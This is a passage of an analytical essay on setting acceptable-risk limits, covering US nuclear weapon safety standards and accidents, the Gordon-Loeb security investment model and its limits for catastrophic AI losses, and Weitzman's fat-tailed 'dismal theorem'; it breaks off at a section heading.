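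Hellman had more trouble with the starting point. Natural disasters killed roughly 500 Americans a year, most of them in storms and floods. If the Army meant to allow the same number of deaths from accidental explosions, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that one very large bomb would kill 50 million people, about a third of the population then. He thought this ridiculous and wondered whether the analysts had been careless or had assumed the worst case.

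Hellman did not discuss a remark by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project that may explain much of the discrepancy. The Project noted that only the Army's wartime limits matched the natural disaster rate, and that the peacetime limits were about a tenth of that rate. That reduces the implied deaths to 5 million. If the allowance were also split equally among the six ranges of yield, the figure would fall to about 800,000, which is believable for a bomb of more than 10 megatons.

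The Project's analysts recommended a stricter limit for the smallest weapons than the formula gave, because they considered a 39% chance of an accident too high. They converted the national limits into limits for each weapon by multiplying the acceptable yearly number of accidents by the years a weapon would spend in the stockpile and dividing by the number of weapons. For example, if 1,000 weapons of 1–10 megatons were kept for ten years, the limit would be 1 in 2 million per weapon. They proposed a design goal of less than 1 in 10 million for all weapons. Using what they called educated guesses, they supposed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental detonations as component failures, so they allowed components only a tenth of the total.

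They also doubted the comparison with natural disasters. They observed that people tend to see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident the public would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists and press for cuts in weapon programmes. An accident might also tempt an enemy to attack, or look like an attack and provoke American retaliation. Floods don't carry this risk of war, so treating a nuclear accident as equivalent to a flood that kills the same number of people understates the possible loss.

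A more basic objection is that a country that survives floods does not necessarily find them acceptable. The government could not prevent earthquakes, but it could decide how many bombs to build and where to fly them. The Project's analysts came close to admitting that the risk was a choice when they concluded that the possibility of an accidental detonation was unacceptable unless an adequate national defence required it.

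### Accidents with sealed weapons

Early in the 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Later in the decade, manufacturers began to seal the material inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use, but only switches and sensors then kept a stray firing signal from reaching the explosives. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how these devices could fail. Many of the switches ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply the same voltage. Sensors that armed a bomb when they detected a fall could also arm it if it was dropped by accident.

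On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two 4-megaton bombs fell out. One hit the ground without its parachute and broke apart. The other's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence on the way down, according to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). The pins meant to keep the bomb safe had been pulled out as the aircraft broke up. The bomb did not detonate because one switch was set to "safe". Parker Jones, who supervised safety work at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to protect it. He described the fourth as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Crews had flown other bombs with the same type of switch already armed, because of shorted wires or mistakes.

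Two more accidents happened within three days in December 1964. In South Dakota, technicians checking a Minuteman missile removed and replaced a fuse several times, which set off a small rocket and dropped a 1.2-megaton warhead 75 feet to the silo floor. In Indiana, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned.

The public learned of the danger from two accidents abroad. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Searchers took until April to recover one of the bombs from the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, where fire destroyed all four of its bombs and contaminated 237,000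 cubic feet of ice, snow and water.

The day after the Thule crash, the military ended its programme of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The expected loss from accidents depends on both how many weapons are exposed to them and how each weapon behaves in a fire. Grounding the bombers reduced the exposure at once, without any new hardware.

### The Walske criteria

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the chance of accidental detonation to one in a million but did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, a physicist who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee on atomic weapons, saw a political danger in the ambiguity. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), by William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, recounts Walske's reasoning. (S2C stands for safety, security and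 control.) Walske reasoned that if the limit applied to each weapon in a stockpile of 10,000, the national risk would be about one in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident.

Walske and the Sandia engineers agreed on separate limits, which he issued on 14 March 1968. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the wording for bombs:

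- In normal environments, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. These are the expected conditions of storage, transport and use, in which the weapon must keep working.
- In abnormal environments, such as fires and crashes, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. The weapon does not have to work afterwards.

Both limits apply before the crew sends the signal that begins to arm the weapon. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the first limit gives a national risk of one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetime, which the participants thought people would probably accept. They chose the numbers by asking what level of risk officials could defend, without comparing the cost of safer weapons with the lives they might save. Walske wrote that he expected the standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons.

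The figure of one in 100,000 leaves out accidents. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Alton Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear explosion. If each had exposed one weapon that exactly met the second limit, the combined chance of a detonation would have been about one in 31,000, so most of the risk that Walske permitted would have come from accidents. His limits also covered only component failures. If the analysts of 1957 were right about human error, it could remain the larger danger even for a weapon that met both limits.

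### Why experience could not prove the numbers

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record without failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each trial is below about 3/*n*. This limit is the chance of failure, *p*, at which *n* trials would have a 5% probability of producing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

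Supporting a limit of one in a million would therefore take about three million accidents without a detonation. The 32 accidents on Donnell's list happened between 1950 and 1980, about one a year, so at that rate collecting the evidence would take almost three million years. The actual record rules out only a chance above about 9% per accident. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because any weapons in the earliest crashes that lacked their nuclear material could not have detonated. If the true chance had been one in 100, or 10,000 times Walske's limit, the probability of 32 accidents without a detonation would still have been 72%.

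Laboratory tests could not supply the missing evidence either. Jeffrey Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that a single safety subsystem fails less than once in 1,000 times, and only for one set of conditions. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. These tests often destroy the hardware, and a real accident can combine fire, crushing and stray electricity in an order that nobody has tested.

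Military contractors tried to calculate the probability instead. They drew fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of small failures could lead to a detonation, and multiplied the probabilities along the branches. Stevens recalled results of about one in 100 billion, which no accident data could support. To test whether anyone could trace every path to disaster, his department built a computer model of an imaginary electric stove whose switches resembled those of early weapons. The model had far more possible failure paths than engineers could examine. If an analyst missed one path, the true probability could be many times higher than the calculated one. Any argument for a very small probability has this weakness.

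Safeguard, an Army missile defence system, showed how such an error could survive official review. In July 1972 Army officials told Walske that the system met a safety limit looser than his own. He asked whether they could support even that figure, and nobody answered until Stevens said that hardware behaved unpredictably in accidents. Their calculation had used a computer program written for normal conditions. Jack Hickman, one of Stevens's analysts, then found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint, one of the system's missiles. The Army corrected the circuits. Because some other hazards remained unpredictable, it also required crews to connect the warhead only when they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

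Stevens accepted some calculations of risk. From 1973 to 1977, Sandia studied the transport of nuclear weapons by truck, rail and air, using national accident records and data on how well each weapon withstood fires and crashes. The study compared the options and did not depend on an exact figure for any of them. It found that aircraft crashes accounted for most of the risk of scattering plutonium, so the government suspended air shipments and bought special trailers for road transport. The method worked because vehicle crashes, like storms, are common enough for their frequency to be measured.

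### What fire did to the safety devices

Sandia's safety department, which Stevens set up in 1968 and 1969, began to test weapon parts by burning, crushing and short-circuiting them. Designers had assumed that heat would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would leave the weapon unable to fire. The tests refuted both assumptions. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and impacts or stray currents could force switches closed.

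The most alarming result was that heat could turn the plastic insulation in circuit boards into char that conducted electricity. This happened to every type Sandia tested, within some range of temperature and time, so a fire could connect circuits that the wiring diagram showed as separate. Sandia had the government stop production of a new warhead, the W72, and recall about five already delivered. Stan Spray, who led the experiments, showed the damaged parts to visiting officials in what became known as the burned-board briefing.

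The engineers then changed what they were trying to prove. Because they could not predict every accident, they looked for a design that would fail safely without requiring them to know which accident had occurred. They called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It depends on three principles:

- Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the parts that can cause a detonation. A metal barrier encloses them in what engineers call an exclusion region.
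- Incompatibility means that the weapon responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A switch in the barrier, known as a strong link, opens the path only after it receives a long coded pattern. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
- Inoperability means that an essential part of the weapon stops working before the barrier fails. Engineers call this part a weak link.

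Suppose that a bomber carrying such a weapon catches fire. Stray current may reach the strong link, but it does not carry the right pattern, so the strong link blocks it. A hot enough fire will eventually melt the barrier and the strong link, but the weak link will fail first because it contains a material with a much lower melting point. When electricity can reach the inside of the weapon, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion. The designers need to know the order in which the parts will fail, but they do not need to know how the fire started or how long it will burn.

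The engineers planned for accidents using the worst-case thinking that critics warn against. Donnell advises them to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity occur in the worst possible order. This did not paralyze them because they only had to decide how a component should behave in a fire, and even the worst fire does not change a metal's melting point. Schneier objected to people using an imagined disaster to settle a whole policy.

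### Barriers that share a cause of failure

No one could collect enough evidence to show that a single switch meets a limit of one in a million. Designers therefore use several barriers and multiply together the probabilities that each will fail. If each of two barriers fails in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. A third barrier that guards against failures in normal conditions lowers the figure to one in a billion. Designers of modern weapons claim to meet both of Walske's limits this way.

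Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities understates the risk when the barriers share a cause of failure. Suppose that one in ten of each barrier's failures has a cause that defeats both, such as a flaw in a shared material. Both barriers then fail in about one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A third barrier with the same flaw would hardly lower that rate.

The Goldsboro accident had already shown that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. If each of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed independently in one accident in 1,000, the chance of any three failing in the same accident would have been about one in 250 million. But when the bomber broke apart, it pulled the pins, released the bomb and let the parachute open, so a single event took the weapon through several steps of an actual attack.

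Engineers try to prevent shared failures by making the barriers different from one another. Brewer recommends separating them physically, using different materials and types of energy, assigning them to different design teams, and hiring independent reviewers to look for connections. These measures make it more plausible that the barriers fail independently, but they can't show that the barriers are independent enough. For shared causes to add no more than one in a million to the risk, they would have to account for at most one in 1,000 of each barrier's failures. Showing this from experience would again take about three million accidents. Brewer acknowledges that testing cannot prove Walske's limits are met and that engineers base their claims of compliance on physics, limited tests, quality control and expert judgment.

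The absence of accidental nuclear detonations since the redesign adds little to the argument that the new weapons are safer, because there were none before it either. The strongest evidence for their safety is the physical explanation of why they should fail safely, together with tests of the parts that explanation depends on. The burned circuit boards give good reason to think the older weapons were less safe, but they are not enough to estimate how often a real crash would have caused a nuclear detonation.

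### Reliability, money and delay

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem. Each switch that prevents an accidental detonation can also prevent an intended one. When Sandia proposed sensors in the late 1950s that would arm a missile warhead only after launch, the Army objected that an extra switch would make the warhead less reliable. Air Force officers also objected to the engineers' name for the sensors, "goofproofers", and said they had no "goof-off" personnel.

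By 1974 Sandia's managers knew that many older bombs lacked the new protection. The first opposition to a recall came from two Sandia vice presidents, who argued at a February meeting that it would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research. Despite their objections, another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote in November to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the bombs. Fowler asked the government to retire or rebuild seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others. Until then, he wanted it to allow alert missions with these weapons only when national security absolutely required them.

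According to Stevens, the officials mostly delayed by requesting a detailed study of each weapon. Graves and the Pentagon's Donald Cotter came to see the burned boards and reacted angrily. Only about half the stockpile had the new safety features by 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia began developing them.

The last major dispute was over the W69, a warhead on short-range missiles that B-52s carried while on alert. In the 1980s senior officials avoided questions about its safety. According to the National Security Archive, the dispute became public after Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the story. At the end of 1990 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney permanently banned loading the missiles on alert bombers in peacetime. Like the end of airborne alert in 1968, his order made accidents less likely without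 changing the weapon's design.

### Whether the upgrades were worth the money

A cost-benefit analyst could object that expensive safety upgrades saved very few expected lives per dollar. If an accidental detonation killed 100,000 people, the loss would be $640 billion at Mueller and Stewart's value of $6.4 million per death. If 10,000 weapons exactly met Walske's limits and went through another 32 accidents, the chance of a detonation would be about one in 24,000. Removing that risk would be worth about $27 million, so an upgrade costing $1 billion would return less than three cents in benefits per dollar spent.

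The calculation assumes that the weapons already meet the limits. If an older design had a one in 1,000 chance of detonating in each accident, 32 accidents would produce an expected loss of about $20 billion, and the same upgrade would be well worth its cost. The accident record is consistent with either probability. The critics' argument about timing is stronger. After the bombers stopped flying armed patrols, there were fewer accidents in which better weapons could prevent a detonation. With only three accidents to come, the expected loss would fall to about $1.9 billion, which would still justify the upgrade, but by a much smaller margin.

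Neither version includes the chance that an accident would start a war, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation, or the cost of a weapon that fails when the country needs it. Both are hard to value, and counting them would support opposite conclusions.

Cost eventually limited the demand for safety. Weaver reports that the government rejected more substantial safety improvements for the B61-12, a multibillion-dollar bomb upgrade, because of their cost and development time. He also describes a general reluctance to spend billions on weapons that appear to meet their requirements. Engineers could therefore cite Walske's limits to demand expensive changes to the older weapons, and officials could cite them to refuse further changes to the newer ones.

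### The same method applied to nuclear war

Hellman extended the natural disaster method from accidents to the failure of nuclear deterrence. He did not necessarily agree that 500 deaths a year was acceptable, but wanted to see what it implied. At that rate, a terrorist bomb that killed 100,000 Americans would be acceptable at most once in 200 years, a probability of 0.5% a year. The physicist Richard Garwin had told Congress that the yearly risk of such an attack was 10–20%, at least twenty times that limit.

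For a full nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans, the acceptable rate falls to once in 200,000 years. When Hellman asked people how long deterrence would last before it failed completely, most thought ten years was too short and 1,000 years too long, which left an estimate of about 100 years. If they were right, the risk was about 2,000 times the limit. Their answers are only guesses, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to check them against. But even if they overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would still be about 20 times the limit.

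This limit is strict, but it is based on expected deaths rather than the worst case, so it never reaches zero. A thousand times as many deaths makes the limit only a thousand times stricter. Hellman noted that some people reject treating human extinction this way, either on moral grounds or because it leaves out the generations who would never be born, and that their arguments would call for an even lower limit.

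The limit is harder to apply than to calculate. Sandia could rebuild a switch when a fire test exposed a weakness, but no laboratory can test deterrence that way, and no single designer controls it, because it depends on the decisions of rival governments.

### Accidents and deliberate acts

The nuclear case partly supports both sides of the argument over extreme risks. Officials stated in numbers how much risk they would accept instead of demanding certainty, but they set the limits so low that nobody could check them against experience. Engineers then had to argue that the weapons were safe by explaining how they worked. AI developers would have difficulty doing the same. A weak link works because a known material melts at a known temperature, but nobody has identified a comparable property that guarantees a large AI model will stop working before its safeguards fail. A warhead also keeps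 roughly the same design for decades, while developers replace AI models within months and may have to gather much of their safety evidence again.

Walske's limits also dealt with accidents. Unlike a fire, a person can study a strong link or try a different code after the first one fails. Sandia's engineers found probabilities much less useful for assessing people who might set off a weapon on purpose. Around 1969, Stevens commissioned a group to decide how much risk the public might accept from a device that would destroy a weapon with its own explosives if someone tampered with it. The group found deliberate acts so hard to assess that it stopped work. The government relied instead on coded locks and on a rule that nobody could be alone with a weapon.

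In 1970 a safety review of the Navy's Polaris missile raised the possibility that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a launch by tampering with the metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy proposed some changes, and the military reviewers who had shared the concern withdrew their objections. Richard Shay, the reviewer from the Atomic Energy Commission, was the only one who still objected, and he arranged a demonstration of how easily someone could get through the shields. Walske agreed with him, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars changing equipment and procedures across the fleet, although nobody had estimated the probability that a sailor would tamper with the shields.

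## Models of how much a firm should spend on security

Unlike Walske, economists who study computer security start by comparing the cost of protection with the losses it prevents. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which presents the best-known model of this kind, concluded that a company should usually spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. Gordon told his university's Smith Brain Trust (2022) that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small businesses. Some writers now apply the 37% figure to AI.

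### The model step by step

The shopkeeper had to decide whether to buy one safeguard at a fixed price. Gordon and Loeb asked how much a company should spend when more money buys more protection. Their company has a set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and it knows three numbers:

- λ is the loss in dollars if someone breaches the information.
- *t* is the probability that someone attacks it.
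- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.

Companies usually have more influence over their own weaknesses than over their attackers, so Gordon and Loeb held *t* fixed and wrote *L* for *t* × λ. The expected loss before any new spending is then *vL*.

Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they called the security breach probability function. They assumed that *S* is smooth and that each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. They also assumed that enough money brings *S* as close to zero as the company likes, but never all the way. The company then chooses *z* to maximize its net benefit:

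Net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar. The best level of spending, *z*, satisfies −∂*S*/∂*z* × *L* = 1, where *S* is the probability of a breach and *L* is the loss if one occurs.

Suppose that *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Let *v* be 0.4, *L* be $1 million and *a* be 0.00001. The expected loss is $400,000, and the condition gives

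*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a* = (√4 − 1)/0.00001 = $100,000

Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach to 20% and saves the company $200,000 of expected loss. Spending a second $100,000 would lower the chance only to 13.3% and save about $67,000, so the company should not spend it.

### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb proved their limit for two families of breach function. The first is *v*/(*az* + 1)^β, with β at least 1, which includes the example above. In this family the best spend never exceeds (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This ceiling is 25% when β is 1, which the example reaches exactly, and 29.6% when β is 2. It approaches 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, as β grows. The second family is *v*^(*az* + 1), and its ceiling is also 1/*e*.

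In the second family, the best spend on very vulnerable information can be zero. With *a* at 0.00001 and *L* at $400,000, it is zero if *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to hide its plan to sell a business unit when so many people know of the plan that watching them all would cost too much.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their conditions. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), they and Lei Zhou report that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended it to many more functions. For example, the limit holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did.

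Gordon and Loeb's 1/*e* limit does not hold for every function that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Jan Willemson (2006) used the function *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the price of complete safety. The best spend can then reach ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1) of the expected loss. With *k* just above 2, that is almost 50%, and Willemson showed how to adjust the function to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions without changing the best spend. With *k* just above 1, it is almost 100%, and the only condition broken is that the second derivative of *S* be continuous, which Willemson saw no reason to require.

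As an example of the second result, suppose *k* is close to 1, so the risk falls in nearly a straight line as spending rises. If complete protection against an expected loss of $400,000 costs $390,000, and every dollar buys the same reduction, each dollar saves about $1.03. The company should therefore spend the whole $390,000, or 97.5% of its expected loss.

Set-up costs can also push worthwhile spending above the limit, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledged. If the company in the first example had to pay $50,000 before any protection worked, its total spending would rise to $150,000, or 37.5% of the expected loss, and it would still be $50,000 better off. Only the shopkeeper's limit, the expected loss itself, holds in all these cases.

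*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends capping spending on controls for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) at about a third of the expected harm, and treats anything more as over-insurance. This advice goes too far, because nobody has shown that controls on AI agents have the kind of diminishing returns that the cap requires. The paper's warning against elaborate reviews of low-stakes actions is sounder, because it does not depend on the cap.

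### A trillion dollars at stake

This example raises *L* to $1 trillion and leaves everything else in the first example unchanged. For simplicity, it also assumes that an attack is certain, so *L* is the whole loss. The best spend becomes (√4,000,000 − 1)/0.00001, or about $200 million, which cuts the chance of the loss from 40% to 1 in 5,000. The loss is a million times larger than in the first example, but the budget is only about 2,000 times larger, because spending here grows roughly with the square root of the loss. Another $200 million would halve the remaining chance but save only $100 million of expected loss, so the company should not spend it.

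That is good advice for an organization that faces many separate risks and can survive any of them, since its savings on some will offset its losses on others. It is much less convincing when the loss would destroy whoever suffers it. Under the formula, a certain loss of $200 million is as bad as a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. The formula also covers only a single period. If the same 1 in 5,000 chance recurred every year, the chance of disaster within a century would be about 2%.

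A figure of $1 trillion is arguably too low for a loss that nobody survives. At Posner's minimum of $600 trillion for human extinction, the best spend is $4.9 billion, which leaves about a 1 in 122,000 chance of the loss. Reaching one in a million, the limit Walske set for each accident, would cost $40 billion, which the formula would justify only for a loss of at least $40 quadrillion. No finite sum reduces the chance to zero in this model, so some risk has to be accepted. Anyone who finds 1 in 5,000 too high must either defend a larger value for the loss or set a limit on the probability directly.

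Gordon and Loeb limited their model to losses (λ) that are finite and below "some very large number", *M*, whose value they did not specify. They wrote that the model was therefore "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets", and they also excluded any other case in which the damage might be catastrophic. They excluded these cases because the model assumes risk neutrality, meaning that the company cares only about the average outcome. They considered this unrealistic for losses above *M*, because people would rather pay the expected loss for certain than gamble on the catastrophe. They expected risk-averse companies to spend more but did not analyze how much more. They also warned that huge losses are difficult to estimate.

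The paper's own terms therefore rule out the trillion-dollar calculation and any use of the 37% limit to cap spending against AI catastrophe. An analyst could still do a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes by assuming a different attitude to risk.

### How much depends on the breach function

The $200 million answer would be fragile even for someone indifferent to risk. The table compares three breach functions from Gordon and Loeb's two families, all with *v* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.00001.

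| Breach function | Best spend for a $1 million loss | Chance left | Best spend for a $1 trillion loss | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*/(*az* + 1) | $100,000 | 20% | $200 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| *v*/(*az* + 1)² | $100,000 | 10% | $20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| *v*^(*az* + 1) | $142,000 | 11% | $1.6 million | 1 in 9 million |

A company that picked the wrong function would still set a reasonable budget for the small loss, but for the large one, the budgets differ by a factor of about 120 and the remaining chances of a loss by about 1,800. A company with good records might learn whether $100,000 of security halves its breaches or quarters them, but it has no records of what happens when it spends a thousand times as much. Under all three functions, a larger loss justifies more spending, though each further cut in risk costs more than the last.

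Even for ordinary losses, there is little evidence for any particular function. Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura studied viruses spread by email and found that the second family fitted better than the first. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson objected that they had compared only those two families and that several other functions could produce the same pattern. He also pointed out that in the second family no amount of spending protects information whose vulnerability is 1, which he thought was not true of any real threat.

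Gordon, Loeb and Zhou worked through the security budget of an imaginary appliance maker, but had to assume the effect of each million dollars spent. They named the value of the information and the probability of a breach as the most uncertain inputs, and argued that rough, systematic estimates are still better than improvised ones. Their argument is reasonable for this company, which spends at most $4 million on any group of data and can correct a mistake in the next year's budget.

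### The company's loss and everyone else's

In the 2002 model, λ is only the company's own loss. A breach can also hurt customers, suppliers and strangers. Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues later added these losses to others, which economists call externalities, to the model, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. The 37% limit then applies to the expected social loss, which is the company's loss plus everyone else's. Because the best level of spending for society is higher than the best level for the company, they concluded that companies need additional incentives to protect others.

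Suppose that a breach in the first example costs the company $1 million and other people $8 million. If the company counts only its own loss, it spends $100,000 and leaves a 20% chance of a breach. If it counts the full $9 million, the best amount to spend is $500,000, which lowers the chance to 6.7%. The company would never spend that much to protect only itself, because $500,000 is more than its entire expected loss of $400,000.

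The difference is larger for a catastrophe. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, even if it causes $1 trillion of damage, so it is judgment-proof against most of the harm. Under the same formula, it would spend about $20 million and leave a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, ten times the chance that would remain if it counted the whole loss. That spending would be right for its shareholders, but society's expected loss would be $2 billion instead of $200 million.

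AI developers may have especially weak incentives to consider losses to others. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that invest heavily may fall behind faster competitors. But competition does not always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In this model, these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, while the developer may invest too little because it is not paid for all the benefit its safety work creates. Tsoy's examples of harm are toxic output, misuse and misinformation, for which customers can often blame a seller, but it is harder to see how customers could reward a developer for preventing a catastrophe.

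Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the idea of externalities directly to catastrophe. Each laboratory gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe when laboratories race with the probability under a common rule, and attributes part of the gap to the contest for leadership and the rest to the danger that laboratories impose on others. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. Making laboratories bear all the danger they add would therefore not be enough to stop the race. The 75% and 25% are assumptions, so the model can help to compare policies but not to estimate how likely catastrophe is.

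A company can also reduce its risk by using less AI. Gordon and Loeb's model does not include this choice, but the model in Choi's *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) does. In Choi's model, wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more harmful, and more capable systems do more harm when breached because companies give them more access. If *c* is the system's capability, *m* the severity of breaches and *r* the company's readiness to use AI, the model's best level of deployment is *c* + *r* + 1 − 2√(*mc*), provided the company buys some security. With *m* at 4 and *r* at 5, the best level falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9.

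Better AI can therefore be a reason to use less of it, at least for a while. Choi expects this effect to shrink or disappear if companies give each system only the data and powers it needs. Choi also expects the effect to occur in more cases when harm to outsiders is counted.

Gordon and Loeb also left out attackers who adapt their methods to new defences. When *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker, the defender's optimal spending could be as high as the entire potential loss.

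## Whether fat-tailed losses defeat cost-benefit analysis

Gordon and Loeb assumed that every loss stays below some very large number. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when nobody knows what that limit is. He proved that, under certain assumptions, people should value a small, guaranteed improvement in the future at an infinite price, a result he called the dismal theorem. His main example was climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other dangers that might deserve the same analysis.

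### How the dismal theorem works

Weitzman imagined people today deciding how much consumption to give up so that people about two centuries from now have one extra unit for certain. The extra unit is worth more if those people turn out to be poor. Economists call its worth marginal utility, and they measure risk aversion by how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls. With a relative risk aversion of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them, and with 3 it makes the unit worth eight times as much. Weitzman averaged marginal utility over every possible future, in four steps:

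1. Future growth has a known average, but nobody knows how widely outcomes spread around it. The scale parameter sets that spread. Weitzman compared it to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.
2. Analysts estimate the scale parameter from a limited number of observations. They begin with a prior, a set of initial beliefs, that makes very large values unlikely but not impossible. No finite set of observations can rule those values out.
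3. To predict growth, analysts average over all the values the scale parameter might have. The large values fatten the tail of the prediction, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. Even if growth follows a thin-tailed bell curve for any known scale, the probability of a disaster now falls only as a power of its size.
4. Marginal utility rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the average is infinite.

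More data make the tail thinner, but the result holds for any finite amount of data.

Fat-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can look alike within the range people have experienced. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one of each to the same two estimates, a 50% chance that climate sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. The chance of 6°C or more was 6% with the fat tail and 2% with the thin one. The chance of 10°C or more was 1.4% with the fat tail, 20,000 times the 7 in 10 million chance with the thin one.

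### A small version

Suppose consumption today is 1 and the chance of future consumption falling below *c* is *c*². The chance of losing more than 90% of consumption is then 1 in 100, and the chance of losing more than 99% is 1 in 10,000. Let marginal utility be *c*⁻³, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 3. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is 100 times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption 1,000 times more valuable, so the value of that unit grows faster than the probability shrinks.

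An analyst who ignores all outcomes below some floor *f* gets an average marginal utility of

∫ 2*c* × *c*⁻³ d*c* = 2(1/*f* − 1), with *c* running from *f* to 1.

The table compares this with a thinner tail, in which the chance of falling below *c* is *c*⁴.

| Floor on consumption | Average with the fat tail (*c*²) | Average with the thinner tail (*c*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 3.96 |
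| 0.001 | 1,998 | 3.996 |

With the thinner tail, the average settles near 4 as the floor is lowered, so the choice of floor hardly matters. With the fat tail, the average grows without limit, so the result depends on the floor chosen. Weitzman counted outcomes worse than the floor as if they happened at the floor. That changes the first two fat-tailed figures to 28 and 298, but the average still grows without limit.

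### Whether an infinite value matters for policy

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the critics into three groups. Some thought the theorem irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, others doubted that the tails were fat, and others objected to the utility function. Millner thought only the objections to the utility function succeeded.

Some economists called Weitzman's result irrelevant because he had calculated the value of the first tiny transfer to the future, not of a whole policy. Someone who might have nothing to eat next winter would pay almost anything for the first guaranteed meal, but once they have it, they would pay only an ordinary price for the next. Similarly, an infinite value for the first unit saved shows only that people should save something, and the best amount to save can still be modest.

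Millner replied that this argument requires a guaranteed transfer, like the meal in the cupboard. Cutting emissions does not guarantee one, because extreme warming remains possible under many policies. In his example, damage rises with the square of the temperature and the probability of extreme warming falls with its square. If spending on emissions cuts does not thin that tail, expected welfare is infinitely bad at every level of spending for any risk aversion of 1.5 or more, so an analyst cannot use it to rank the policies. His reply applies at least as well to human extinction, since nobody can store up consumption for people who will not exist.

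### Whether the tails are fat enough

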